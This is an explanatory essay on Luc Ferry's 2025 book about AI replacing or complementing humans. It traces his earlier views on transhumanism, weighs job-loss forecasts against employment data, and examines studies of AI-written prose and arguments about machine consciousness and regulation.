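# Luc Ferry's "IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?"

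## The 2025 book and Ferry's position in 2016

*IA : grand remplacement ou complémentarité ?* ("AI: great replacement or complementarity?") is a book by the French philosopher Luc Ferry about how artificial intelligence will affect work, art, law and our idea of the human being. Éditions de l'Observatoire published it on 15 January 2025. Replacement here means that AI does a person's work, so the person is no longer needed for it. Complementarity means that humans and AI each contribute something the other lacks, so human work keeps or gains value.

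Ferry taught political science and philosophy before serving as minister for youth, national education and research under President Jacques Chirac from May 2002 to March 2004. As a secular humanist, he looks for the worth and meaning of human life in human beings, not in God. He has spent decades attacking deep ecology and animal rights because he thinks they give nature a moral standing it doesn't have. This matters here because someone who does not hold nature sacred has no objection in principle to altering human biology.

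The publisher's summary of Ferry's book starts in 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and moves on to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It then lists seven questions: why these systems perform so unexpectedly well, whether there will be companies without employees, whether AI can create in arts and letters, whether machines can be conscious, whether we are heading towards immortality, how we should regulate, and how we can ward off fear by organising complementarity between AI and humans. The summary is sales copy, and its questions don't show how Ferry answers them.

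### The title

"Grand remplacement" is a loaded phrase in France. It refers to a far-right conspiracy theory, debunked by researchers, that elites are deliberately replacing Europe's white population with non-European immigrants, especially from Muslim countries. The writer Renaud Camus made the phrase famous with his 2011 book of that name. Ferry's title applies it to AI and poses it as a question. The publisher doesn't explain why the title uses the phrase.

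The lawyer Arnaud Touati also borrowed the phrase "grand remplacement", without Ferry's question mark, for his book *Le Grand Remplacement Numérique*, which Laye (2026) reviewed in an article of the same name. Touati argues that AI now threatens managers and office workers as machines once threatened manual workers.

### What an LLM is, and why it surprised people

An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, set at random. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the program assign a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

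The result continues text well but makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may just produce more questions. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic checks score highest. To write a reply, the finished program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually doesn't pick the most likely token every time. With one common setting, it draws at random from the *k* most likely tokens, and with another, from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed a chosen value. Because of this randomness, the same question can get two different answers.

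Such a narrow exercise produced a surprising range of abilities. Nobody wrote rules for translating, summarising or programming into these systems, yet larger networks trained on more text could do all three, sometimes after seeing only a couple of examples. A plausible explanation is that being able to do a sum helps a system predict the last line of a worked one. But researchers could not say beforehand which ability would appear at which size, and they still only partly understand the inner workings. Deep Blue is a rather poor precedent in this respect, because IBM's engineers built it only for chess. It searched some 200 million positions a second and could do nothing else.

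Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the publisher also calls "super-IA", is AI that performs as well as or better than humans on nearly all intellectual tasks. This differs from strong AI, a term that goes back to the philosopher John Searle in 1980. Weak AI performs intelligent tasks, while strong AI would also have consciousness and understanding, so a system could be an AGI and still be weak AI. The publisher writes that most researchers in the field expect AGI within the next decade. Even if they are right, we can't infer from this whether machines will become conscious.

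### The book of 2016

The publisher credits Ferry with ten years of research on the subject, which goes back to about the time of his *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016). Plon published that book with a subtitle about how "technomedicine" and the "uberisation of the world" would upend our lives. AI was not yet the main subject. Ferry treated it as one part of what he and others at the time called NBIC: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, with AI and robotics included under cognitive science.

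His introduction, available in Spanish in Alianza Editorial's *La revolución transhumanista*, opens with a Chinese team that tried in 2015 to modify the genome of 83 human embryos. He then sets out his basic contrast between doctors, who since antiquity have tried to repair what disease has damaged, and transhumanists, who want to go beyond healing and use technology to improve human bodies and minds.

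Ferry doesn't think the line between treatment and enhancement is clean. Cosmetic surgery cures no disease, and vaccines are hard to put on either side. He reports a favourite transhumanist example of two men about 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his parents are short. If both suffer from their height, why should a doctor treat only one? He also discusses a German company's retinal chip for people going blind from retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that affects about 40,000 people in France. The chip is meant to cure, but it leaves a human being with a machine part. Ferry sees no reasonable grounds for opposing the repair of defective genes in embryos, should it become possible.

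Ferry does oppose posthumanism, the more radical project of merging humans with machines or creating successors to them. In Alianza Editorial's text, he divides the movement into two camps. The first wants to improve human beings while leaving them human, and Ferry places it in a humanist tradition of belief in endless human perfectibility, from Pico della Mirandola to Condorcet. The second, which he identifies with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, wants a new species, hybridised with machines far more intelligent than we are. Ferry considers this a break with humanism in every form. Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the Brazilian edition, finds the same division in the first chapter, between "biological transhumanism" and "cybernetic posthumanism".

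Readers who miss the division form opposite impressions of Ferry. One reviewer in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin describes him as very humanist and shares his "fears and reservations". Another contributor to the newspaper calls him a supporter of transhumanism who thinks the revolution inevitable. Both views have some basis, since Ferry calls talk of a "transhumanist nightmare" as stupid as talk of transhumanist salvation, but also finds the prospect of hybrid creatures terrifying.

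Vilaça recommends the book as an introduction but thinks it unreliable in places. Ferry presents transhumanism as an American ideology, although Vilaça traces its development to Britain and to scholars around Oxford. Ferry also writes that transhumanists consider the therapeutic model obsolete, whereas most of them see therapy as one kind of enhancement and nobody proposes to drop it. Vilaça also objects to the religious language in a phrase about the movement's "prophets" and "clergy". This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Spanish translation has "intellectuals" where the Brazilian one has "clergy", though both have "prophets".

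#### Uber and the transhumanists

The third chapter turns to Uber, Airbnb and the car-sharing company BlaBlaCar. Ferry treats them alongside gene editing because he thinks they share a technological base (big data, connected objects, AI), a liberal politics and a philosophy. Transhumanists want to replace the genetic lottery with choice, while platform users want access to a car or a room without the burdens of owning one. In both cases, he argues, people take control of what used to be left to fate or custom.

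The technology that transhumanism and the platform economy share is weak evidence of a link between them, because by 2016 most industries ran on data and software. The argument about choice is more interesting, though it points to a shared attitude more than a link between the movements themselves. Vilaça sees no intrinsic connection between the two.

The economic analysis holds without the link. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin had predicted that sharing networks would eclipse capitalism. Ferry thought the opposite, arguing that the platforms put a price on things people had never sold before, such as the spare room or the empty car seat, and that this is capitalism with fewer rules. Parra Ferreras (2021), in *La Revolución Transhumanista*, highlights Ferry's comparison between iTunes, with millions of sales and no shop to pay for, and the local record shop, which has rent, stock and limited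 shelves. Ferry also asked in his introduction whether automation and the platforms were bringing the "end of work" or growth without jobs, but he did not answer the question there.

#### Between banning and allowing everything

Ferry's key word in 2016 was regulation. He called it equally untenable to stop everything in the name of a sacred human nature and to allow everything that science makes possible.

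Ferry argues against prohibition by asking the reader to imagine that doctors could eradicate Alzheimer's or Huntington's disease, but only by irreversibly changing the human genome. He asks who would seriously refuse, and expects religious resistance to give way to the wish to escape suffering. He also used the French authorities' ban on UberPop, a cheap ride service, as an example of a failed prohibition, comparing it to stopping the Amazon with a tea strainer. He argues against laissez-faire by pointing to hybrids of human, machine and animal, and to the inequality that would follow if only some people could buy the new medicine.

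He was frank about the difficulty. The technologies develop very fast, few politicians or voters understand them, and the companies behind them are enormous. Interacció, a Catalan cultural site, took his message to be that setting limits is the only democratic way forward, and Parra Ferreras stresses his low opinion of what European politicians know about technology. (The complaint has lasted. In 2025 his publisher writes that no politician has yet grasped what is at stake in AI.)

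Ferry wanted regulation at the international level and praised a 2009 report for the European Parliament for starting to think about its conditions. Vilaça agrees with him that the market cannot regulate itself here, but remarks that neither of them has a proposal for regulation. In 2016, then, the middle way was a good description of two mistakes to avoid, but it did not yet specify what limits legislators should set or who would enforce them.

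### São Paulo, 2019

By 2019 AI had become central to Ferry's argument. He gave the closing lecture of that year's season of Fronteiras do Pensamento, a lecture series in São Paulo. Luciana Thomé's *As mudanças da terceira revolução industrial* summarises the lecture with long quotations. Ferry now described the platform economy as a consequence of AI. Drivers with a navigation app no longer need to have learned the streets, so amateurs can compete with professionals. Hotel owners who pay taxes and follow fire rules call such competition unfair, while a family with a spare room and an unemployed son wants the state to leave it alone. Ferry thought both had a good case, and compared them to Antigone and the king in Sophocles.

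He also answered the question about work that his 2016 introduction had left open. He predicted that self-driving vehicles would put taxi and lorry drivers out of a job and that planes would need one pilot instead of two. But he did not expect work to end, because new products keep creating jobs. His example was the mobile phone, which nobody had carried 25 years earlier and which now had more than 80 million subscriptions in France, a country of 67 million inhabitants. He rejected a universal basic income, which he said would produce an "atrocious" society. The mobile phone is evidence that a new technology can create jobs on a large scale, but not that those jobs will go to the drivers or that the next technology will need as many people.

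The lecture also contains his clearest early statement on strong AI. As Thomé reports it, Ferry distinguished three kinds of AI. Narrow weak AI does one task, such as playing chess or spotting a cancer. Broader weak AI learns across many tasks and might diagnose illness better than doctors, but without being aware of itself. Strong AI would be an artificial brain, made of silicon instead of carbon, that really thinks and feels emotions such as love, anger and jealousy. Ferry mentioned the Blue Brain project, which set out to simulate mammalian brains on computers, and said of strong AI, "I don't believe in it." So he could expect a great deal from AI in medicine or transport without expecting a machine with a mind. His practical worry was that only the United States and China were in the race.

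### Immortality

Immortality in this debate means not dying of old age. People would still die by accident, murder or suicide. In Alianza Editorial's text, Ferry first gives the case against it. Individuals serve little evolutionary purpose once they have raised their offspring, the geneticist Axel Kahn warns that improving one aspect of an organism can cause disaster in another, and no verifiable experiment suggests that anyone can halt ageing. Ferry accepts all of this but adds that a considerable extension of life is far from unthinkable, citing work on fungi and fruit flies and the promise of stem cells. Ruling it out in advance, he says, might itself be ideology. He concedes that the brain will long remain the hardest organ to rejuvenate.

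In 2016, Ferry concluded that nobody knows whether death can be delayed indefinitely. That is fair, but he relies on a reversed burden of proof that he himself attributes to the transhumanists: who can claim that delaying death will always be impossible? Nobody can, but this is very weak evidence that it will happen.

Ferry separately considered whether people should want to be nearly immortal. He wondered whether they would still get up for work and have children, and whether they would tire of love affairs, and he noted that a book without an end has no meaning. He still tended to think that people who love life would be delighted to have more of it and clever enough to handle the problems. Parra Ferreras opens her review with Ferry's well-known remark that it would be great to live to 300 because there are so many women to love and so many books to read.

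By 2019 Ferry sounded surer about long lives. He told the São Paulo audience that a lifespan of 130 years was "for tomorrow", and he thought his daughters might reach it in good health. The longest documented human life is 122 years, and Thomé reports no evidence from Ferry for the higher figure. But Ferry treated both strong AI and immortality through an artificial brain as fantasies.

The only source for 2025 is the publisher's list of the seven questions in Ferry's book, the fifth of which is "Vers l'immortalité ?". The publisher does not give his answer, so the list is no evidence of whether he had changed his mind since São Paulo.

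## Work: forecasts of job loss and the employment record

The second question on the publisher's list is "Des entreprises sans salariés ?" (companies without employees?). This goes much further than companies with fewer employees, because AI would have to do everything in the firm, including tasks outside anyone's contract and dealing with angry customers who want to speak to a person. The publisher doesn't give the book's answer, so the best evidence of Ferry's current views on work is his public statements since the book.

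Ferry lectured at the opening of a conference on AI ethics in Goiânia, Brazil, on 20 November 2025. The local newspaper O Popular lists mass unemployment among his reasons for wanting governments to regulate AI. He also proposed steering children towards jobs that rely heavily on human relationships, so that AI does not replace them. The newspaper does not report when he expects the unemployment or which jobs he has in mind.

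Ferry sounds more worried than he did in São Paulo in 2019. Thomé reported that he then expected taxi and lorry drivers to lose their jobs but thought new products would keep creating others. He now tells a whole generation to look for work with people, which suggests he thinks much office work is at risk too.

The advice is sensible for one family, but it has a problem as a plan for everyone, because the number of jobs in care, teaching or counselling depends on what other people can and will pay for. If a country's translators and accountants all retrain as counsellors, counsellors' wages will probably fall. The advice also assumes that people will still want a human when a machine offers much the same service for almost nothing. Some surely will, but nobody knows how many.

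### Bill Gates and the 90%

On 13 May 2026 Le Figaro published a column by Ferry on four scenarios for a "post-work world". According to the newspaper's summary, which appears on a news aggregator as Ground News' *Luc Ferry* (2026), the world could change in four ways if AI assistants and smart robots eliminated 90% of jobs, as Bill Gates predicts. The summary doesn't name the scenarios.

The column is poor evidence that Ferry himself expects 90% of jobs to disappear. He takes the figure from someone else and asks what would happen if it were right, which he can do without believing it.

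It's also doubtful that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted this. DailyAI's *Bill Gates* (2025) covers interviews from early 2025 in which he said he expected AI to take over "most things" within ten years, including key roles in medicine and education. On NBC's *The Tonight Show* he said that great medical advice and great tutoring would become "free, commonplace". He may have given a percentage on some other occasion, but "most things" could mean 55%, and AI could do most things without replacing most jobs. Most families have never hired a tutor, for example, so giving them a free one would not put anyone out of work. DailyAI's headline changed "most things" to "most human jobs", and Le Figaro's summary puts the figure at 90%.

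Gates's two examples, medicine and education, are a problem for Ferry because most people would look there first for work built on human relationships. If AI does take over the key roles in those fields, the advice Ferry gave in Goiânia won't protect many children. If patients and pupils insist on a person, the 90% figure is probably too high, since health, social care and education employ roughly a fifth of French workers.

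If the 90% forecast did come true, wages could no longer support most households. If the French shared the remaining tenth of the work equally, each worker would have three and a half hours a week instead of the statutory 35. In 2019 Ferry rejected a universal basic income as the recipe for an "atrocious" society. Anyone who takes the forecast seriously but rejects a basic income needs another way for people without wages to buy what the machines produce, such as shares in the companies that own the machines or state-funded jobs.

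People would also need something to do. Lamy (2026), in *AI and the end of the "work value"*, thinks a society without necessary labour is a credible prospect. He understands why this worries people, since modern societies have long tied human dignity to productive activity, but he argues that the tie is a fairly recent historical construct. If he is right, people may adapt to life without work better than we fear. But his argument is about dignity and doesn't solve the problem of lost income.

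### When researchers expect AGI

AI could hardly eliminate 90% of jobs without becoming AGI, and it would also need very good robots. So it matters a lot whether most researchers expect AGI within the next decade (by about 2035), as the publisher claims. The largest survey before the book appeared doesn't support that claim.

Katja Grace and colleagues published that survey in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance by 2116 that machines would be able to take over every occupation completely. This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that did every task better could presumably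 do every occupation. A gap of almost 70 years between the answers to two such similar questions is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single date.

The survey doesn't rule out AGI by 2035. Its 50% date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before, and AI has improved a great deal since late 2023. But saying there is a substantial chance of AGI within a decade is a much weaker claim than the publisher's.

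### How many jobs a faster worker costs

Most official forecasts of job loss are far below 90%. In its summary of a May 2024 seminar, DG Trésor, the French Treasury, gives a range from 5% of jobs (International Labour Organization and the French government's AI commission) to 30% in advanced economies (International Monetary Fund). These are gross figures, so they leave out any new jobs that AI creates.

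How far the net figure differs from the gross one depends largely on demand. Imagine an office where ten workers handle 100 files a day, or ten files each. (The numbers are invented.) AI doubles each worker's output to 20. The number of workers the office needs is the number of files divided by 20:

| Files a day | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | −5 |
| 160 | 8 | −2 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 |
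| 300 | 15 | +5 |

Staff falls by half in one row and rises by half in another, although the software is the same in both. Employment grows only if demand grows faster than output per worker.

Demand may grow because the service gets cheaper. Suppose wages are the office's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price of a file falls by half. The price elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If it is constant, halving the price multiplies demand by 2 to the power of *e*. At *e* = 1, the office gets 200 files and keeps its ten workers. The 300 files correspond to an elasticity of about 1.6 and the 160 files to about 0.7. Real offices also pay rent and keep some of the savings as profit, so their prices fall by less and customers have to respond more strongly to save the ten jobs.

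The French essay *Réinventer le travail sans emploi* (2017) has a similar example with a gloomier result. It argues that if ten people with the same tasks lose 30% of them, it is "evident" that the employer will reorganise the work around seven people. This is correct if demand stays the same, but if demand rises by 43%, the employer needs all ten again. The essay allows for new jobs in the economy as a whole but still considers a loss of 10% intolerable.

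*IA et Travail* (2026), by SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, focuses on how tasks change rather than on which jobs are threatened. It recommends using AI to shorten delays and raise real production capacity instead of cutting jobs. This works where demand already exceeds what the staff can handle, as in a court with a two-year backlog or the office with 300 files. A payroll department has no use for the extra capacity, because the number of employees limits how many payslips are needed.

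Even if the total number of jobs grows, some of the original ten workers may lose theirs. The office with 300 files might hire ten new people who are good with the software and let five of the original ten go. SKEMA Publika also warns that AI won't augment every employee. A 2026 column in Polytechnique Insights, the review of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, similarly describes AI as an amplifier of value for people who prepare for it and of inequality for those left behind.

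Demography could soften the smaller job losses. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, thinks that falling birth rates in industrialised countries point more to serious hiring shortages in the coming decades than to the end of work. In the office with 160 files, two workers might retire instead of being laid off. Retirements would help with a loss of 10% or 20% spread over many years, but hardly with a loss of 90% in ten years.

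Higher demand can preserve jobs only if AI leaves part of the work to people. If AI saves nine tenths of the time each file takes, a worker handles ten times as many, and demand must rise from 100 to 1,000 files a day to keep everyone employed. Once AI does the whole file, the office needs no workers, however many files it receives. This is the case of the company without employees, and it also weakens Ferry's 2019 argument about new products. The mobile phone created jobs because people had to design, sell and repair it. If AI can do all of that too, a new product creates few jobs unless customers want a human being for some part of it.

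### What the employment figures show

Job losses on that scale have not happened yet. Some companies say they are laying people off because of AI, but adding up their announcements may not give an accurate count of the jobs lost to AI.

Such a count is a bad measure of AI's effect. Companies choose which reason to announce, and AI sounds better to investors than overhiring or falling sales. Other companies may not mention AI, to avoid a dispute with their staff. An agency that loses its customers to a cheaper rival using AI will probably blame weak demand. The count also misses everyone whom a company would have hired without AI. In the example of the office with 160 files, it includes neither the two workers who retired nor the two young people who might have replaced them.

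French unemployment rose from about 7.5% in the spring of 2025 to nearly 8% at the end of the year, according to the national statistics office, INSEE. This rise doesn't establish that AI is to blame, because the economy was growing slowly and, since January 2025, a new law has registered recipients of the minimum income benefit with the state employment service, which can raise the number of people counted as unemployed. A better test of AI's effect would compare hiring in occupations that use AI heavily with hiring in similar ones that don't.

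These fairly calm figures count against one version of the 90% forecast, in which jobs disappear at a steady pace. If 90% of jobs were to go that way in the ten years from March 2025, about 7% would have gone by the end of 2025, when French unemployment had risen by only about half a percentage point. Anyone who believes the forecast therefore has to expect nearly all of the losses to come later, from better systems or from companies that have not yet reorganised around the ones they have. The office example shows why this is possible. Employment can hold up for years while AI takes over more and more of each file, then collapse when AI takes over the last part. But today's figures don't support the forecast, and the claim that the losses are still to come gets weaker with each year that passes without them.

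A sharp rise in unemployment would also be hard to interpret. In POID's *France 24*, a short item from a research programme at the London School of Economics, the economist Philippe Aghion says that AI brings new activities but may destroy jobs before it creates them. If he is right, the rise could be the first stage of an adjustment, but for some time it would look the same as the start of a post-work world.

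## Human specificity: creative tests and the argument about consciousness

Ferry's advice to steer children towards work with people depends on people being able to offer something machines can't. Two of the seven questions on the publisher's list bear on this, "Des IA créatives dans les arts et lettres ?" (creative AIs in arts and letters?) and "Des machines conscientes ?" (conscious machines?). A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other, since a program could write a novel that makes readers cry without feeling anything, and a newborn baby feels a great deal without being able to write.

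The publisher doesn't give Ferry's answer to either question. He has spoken briefly about machine consciousness elsewhere. On art, the closest thing to an answer is a view of Mozart he set out in 1998, long before LLMs.

### Does AI write better than the best humans?

The publisher's summary of Ferry's book claims that LLMs now produce texts, images and videos at a level far above that of the most talented humans. This is obviously true if it refers to speed. Researchers can test whether it is also true of quality by showing people unlabelled work by humans and machines and asking which they prefer.

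In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had writers with graduate training in creative writing compete against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both sides wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, both experts and lay people, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

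When the researchers gave the programs only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 mean a preference for the human passages. Lay readers' preferences were mixed. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The extra training, which typically cost about $81 per author, had removed the clichés and other habits that make AI prose recognisable.

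This counts against the publisher's claim as it stood in January 2025. The study came out nine months later, and even then ordinary chatbots lost to trained writers when experts judged short passages of literary prose. The result with extra training is much more impressive, and models have improved since. But the human competitors were not the award-winning authors themselves, and they were imitating someone else, which is probably not how a good novelist does her best work. The passages were also only 450 words long, too short to need a plot.

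In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave each of 1,634 participants ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. Participants correctly told human from machine 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The readers were not experts, and Porter and Machery think they liked the AI poems because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the real ones for machine incoherence. Their preference doesn't show that ChatGPT is a better poet than those it imitated.

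Any such preference is also limited evidence of creativity, which usually means making something both new and valuable. A blind comparison measures whether readers value the text but does little to test whether it is new, especially when the task is to imitate a style somebody else invented. Producing a sentence that has never existed before is not enough either. LLMs do this all the time because their word choice is partly random, and picking words from a dictionary by rolling dice would do it too. An AI that developed a style other writers then wanted to copy would be better evidence.

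Ferry judges Mozart by a different standard. Charles (1998) interviewed him at length about freedom and what makes someone an individual in *Luc Ferry ou le pari de la liberté*. Ferry said that a great work of art comes from a particular author, culture and moment but can mean something to all of humanity. In his view, Mozart became unique and irreplaceable by joining that particular origin with universal meaning.

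Ferry was talking about people, so applying his view to AI extends it. On the extended view, a convincing new "Mozart" sonata by a machine would not count as the same achievement, because nobody started from a particular life and reached beyond it. This is a decent reason to care who made a work. But it concerns the work's origin, so no blind test could count for or against it, and it doesn't predict what machines will be able to compose. It also assumes that the machine isn't conscious, which is still in question.

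### What Ferry said about conscious machines

In São Paulo in 2019, Ferry said he did not believe in strong AI, but Thomé does not record why. Ferry remarked only that "the brain is the seat of the emotions" when describing the project of a silicon brain with feelings.

He could have meant that nobody will manage to build such a brain, or that even a perfect copy would not be conscious. The first is a doubt about engineering, and it has some support. Blue Brain, the project he mentioned, published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015 and closed in 2024, while a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. But this only shows that copying a brain neuron by neuron is very hard. There may be other ways to build a conscious machine, just as engineers built aeroplanes without copying feathers.

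The second doubt would need an argument about what consciousness requires. One common argument is that feelings need a living body, with hunger, hormones and a heartbeat. Ferry's remark about the brain doesn't fit this argument well, because it places emotions in the brain rather than the rest of the body. But he may only have been describing how the project's supporters think.

### Freedom and materialism

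The 1998 interview gives a better idea of why Ferry might object in principle. At the time he was running a seminar on biology and philosophy with the biologist Jean-Didier Vincent. Ferry thought materialism, the view that everything is physical, including our thoughts and choices, had faded from French intellectual life along with Marxism. He told Charles it was coming back through biologists such as Jean-Pierre Changeux, who looked for natural foundations of ethics. Ferry didn't believe in this programme but thought it deserved serious discussion because it seemed to rest on hard science.

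Ferry opposed this view with an idea of freedom that he traced to Rousseau and Kant. People are born into a body, a social class, a language and a nation, and freedom is the ability to tear oneself away from these "codes". He borrowed Sartre's distinction between a situation and a determination. Being born poor or male is a situation. It influences what a person does and sometimes determines it, but it doesn't have to. Ferry gave surprising acts of generosity as an example of how people escape their situation. He also argued that anyone who votes or defends an opinion must regard the choice as their own, not as their family or nation speaking through them.

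An argument against conscious machines could run like this:

1. Human beings can tear themselves away from the natural and social codes they were born into.
2. If materialism is true, every choice is the necessary result of earlier causes, so nobody can do this.
3. So materialism is false, at least about human beings.
4. A machine is only matter and program, so it can't tear itself away from its code.
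5. Only a being that can do so is conscious.
6. So no machine is conscious.

Ferry holds roughly the first three steps. The other three are a reconstruction, because the interview doesn't mention machines.

The weakest step is the claim that consciousness requires freedom. Ferry doesn't think animals are free in his sense, and quotes Fichte's line that "the animal is what it is". But a dog that burns its paw is surely in pain. If a dog can feel pain without being able to rise above its nature, a machine might too. Lack of freedom would be a good reason not to give a machine the vote or hold it responsible for a crime, but it doesn't show that the machine feels nothing.

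Many philosophers would also reject the claim that materialism rules out freedom. Compatibilists think a choice can be free even if it has causes, as long as they are the right kind, such as the person's own reasons and values. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards this view. If compatibilists are right, Ferry can defend human freedom without rejecting materialism, but he loses this argument against the machine.

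Ferry acknowledged that his starting point, freedom, was unfalsifiable. He and his friend André Comte-Sponville, a materialist philosopher who started from necessity, agreed that both were metaphysical hypotheses and that choosing between them was a matter of belief. That's a reasonable position, but an argument that starts from such a belief won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share it. Ferry's point about voting and arguing doesn't show that we are free, since we might have to think of ourselves as free and still be wrong.

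### The functionalist objection

Functionalists object to any argument that excludes machines because of what they are made of. They define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by damage and leads to distress, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. An octopus can presumably be in such a state, even though its nervous system is very different from ours. If so, a silicon system with the right organisation could be too.

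In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what the brain is made of. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, and you notice nothing. They go on until your whole brain is silicon. Since each chip does what its neuron did, you still behave the same and still say that coffee smells good. If you have lost your experience, it either vanished at one particular chip, which seems arbitrary, or faded slowly while you went on insisting that nothing had changed, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that you kept it.

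This is awkward for Ferry because he has already accepted the first step. In 2016 he counted the German retinal chip as a cure, and nobody thinks a patient's sight is less real because a machine part helps produce it. Ferry would have to explain why a chip further along the visual system is different.

The argument assumes that a chip could copy everything about a neuron that matters, including its chemistry, and nobody knows whether this is possible. It also doesn't show that today's chatbots are conscious, since an LLM is not a copy of a brain and might have the wrong organisation. Researchers disagree about whether organisation is enough for consciousness. Soffer (2026) explains in *L'intelligence artificielle pourrait-elle être consciente?* that some scientists tie consciousness closely to the biological brain, while others think it depends mainly on how the brain processes information.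 Soffer presents an article by Ulysse Klatzmann and Adrien Doerig, who leave aside whether current systems are conscious and ask what we can learn about the question from biology.

Ferry could reply, as Searle does, that simulating a process is not the same as having it, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Andler and Khamassi (2025), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, describe a pocket calculator as a physical system that displays one mark after someone presses three others, and it adds 3 and 5 only because we interpret the marks as numbers. They use the example to explain information processing, but a critic of functionalism who sides with Searle could argue that pain is different, because a toothache hurts even if nobody interprets it. Neither Charles nor Thomé records Ferry making this reply.

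Searle's explanation of the difference would not suit Ferry very well either. Searle holds that brains produce consciousness biologically, as the stomach produces digestion. Ferry has long resisted biologists who explain human beings by their biology, so he would be relying on his opponents' kind of explanation to defend what matters most to him. He could say that a living brain is necessary for a mind but doesn't determine what the mind chooses, in line with his distinction between situation and determination. He would still have to explain why a mind requires living tissue.

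A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence that it has any, because it has learned from billions of sentences by people describing theirs. Users are also easily misled. In a note presented in ENS-PSL's *Vivre avec l'IA ?*, the Institut Jean Nicod finds that people regularly treat AI tools as if they were human, and calls for new definitions of concepts such as consciousness and creativity.

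### Is the comparison itself a mistake?

Some French philosophers think this debate starts from a wrong assumption, and the publisher's summary illustrates their objection. It describes Deep Blue's victory as the moment when a machine "without a soul" surpassed human intelligence in its purest form, as if humans and machines were competing on a single scale with chess at the top.

Andler and Khamassi point out that we have no agreed definition of intelligence, only examples of it. Without a definition, we can't say which human tasks machines will never be able to do. They distinguish two aims that AI researchers have had from the beginning. One was to make a synthetic intelligence, identical to ours but produced differently, as a chemist can make the same vanillin found in a vanilla pod. The other was to make an ersatz, which serves the same purpose without being the same thing, as chicory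 does for coffee. They add that an ersatz can outperform the original at some tasks, such as chess.

Early researchers soon gave up on building a synthetic intelligence, meaning a real copy of ours, because it was too hard. They set aside consciousness, understanding, emotion and the sense of being the author of one's actions, all of which such a copy would have. Deep Blue's win is therefore very little evidence that machines are catching up with the human mind. But this history doesn't prove that today's systems lack consciousness, since LLMs have acquired other abilities that nobody programmed, such as translation.

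Daniel Andler had already called both kinds of intelligence enigmas in *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (2023). He distinguishes an enigma from a problem and from a mystery, which is beyond our understanding. In his opening example, a pregnant dolphin signals to a researcher that she too is pregnant, before the woman knows it herself. This is clearly intelligent, but it would be odd to ask whether the dolphin is ahead of or behind Deep Blue.

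The philosopher Anne Alombert is more concerned with how the comparison affects our idea of human beings. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), she treats generative AI as a kind of writing machine and wants us to question the view of humanity behind how people talk about it. She also warns that people who let a program write for them come to depend on it. She cites an MIT preprint on the "cognitive debt" of ChatGPT users, though with only 54 participants it is early evidence at best. Her worry would apply even if Ferry were right about strong AI, because it doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious.

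An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) adds a political objection, drawing on the philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Georges Canguilhem. Canguilhem thought that scientists' legitimate comparisons between brains and computers had turned into advertising and then propaganda, which hid the people making decisions behind an anonymous machine. The essay concludes that we are facing a new industrial revolution and not the arrival of a digital mind. The objection is a useful corrective to a word like "replacement", because if a magazine stops hiring illustrators, its editor made that decision, not the image generator.

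The criticism works better against talk of machines overtaking us than against the question of consciousness. A company may well profit if people believe its chatbot has a mind, but that isn't evidence about whether the chatbot has one. People who buy novels or hire translators will still compare human and machine work, even if philosophers persuade them that the two kinds of intelligence have little in common.

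## Regulation and cooperation between humans and AI

The last two questions on the publisher's list are how to regulate AI and how to ward off fear by organising complementarity. Ferry gave partial answers to both in his lecture in Goiânia in November 2025.

### Three urgent rules

According to O Popular's *IA é guiada por valores humanos, diz Luc Ferry* (2025), Ferry called three measures especially urgent: requiring people to identify content made with AI, ending anonymous accounts on social networks, and making platforms share legal liability for what circulates on them. He worried about deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) and about crimes that exploit how hard they are to tell from real ones.

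Ferry's proposal is more specific than in 2016, when he suggested no particular limits. His subject has also changed, from gene editing and hybrids to online media. Two of his three rules would apply equally to lies written without AI. None of the rules addresses mass unemployment, which he also gives as a reason to regulate.

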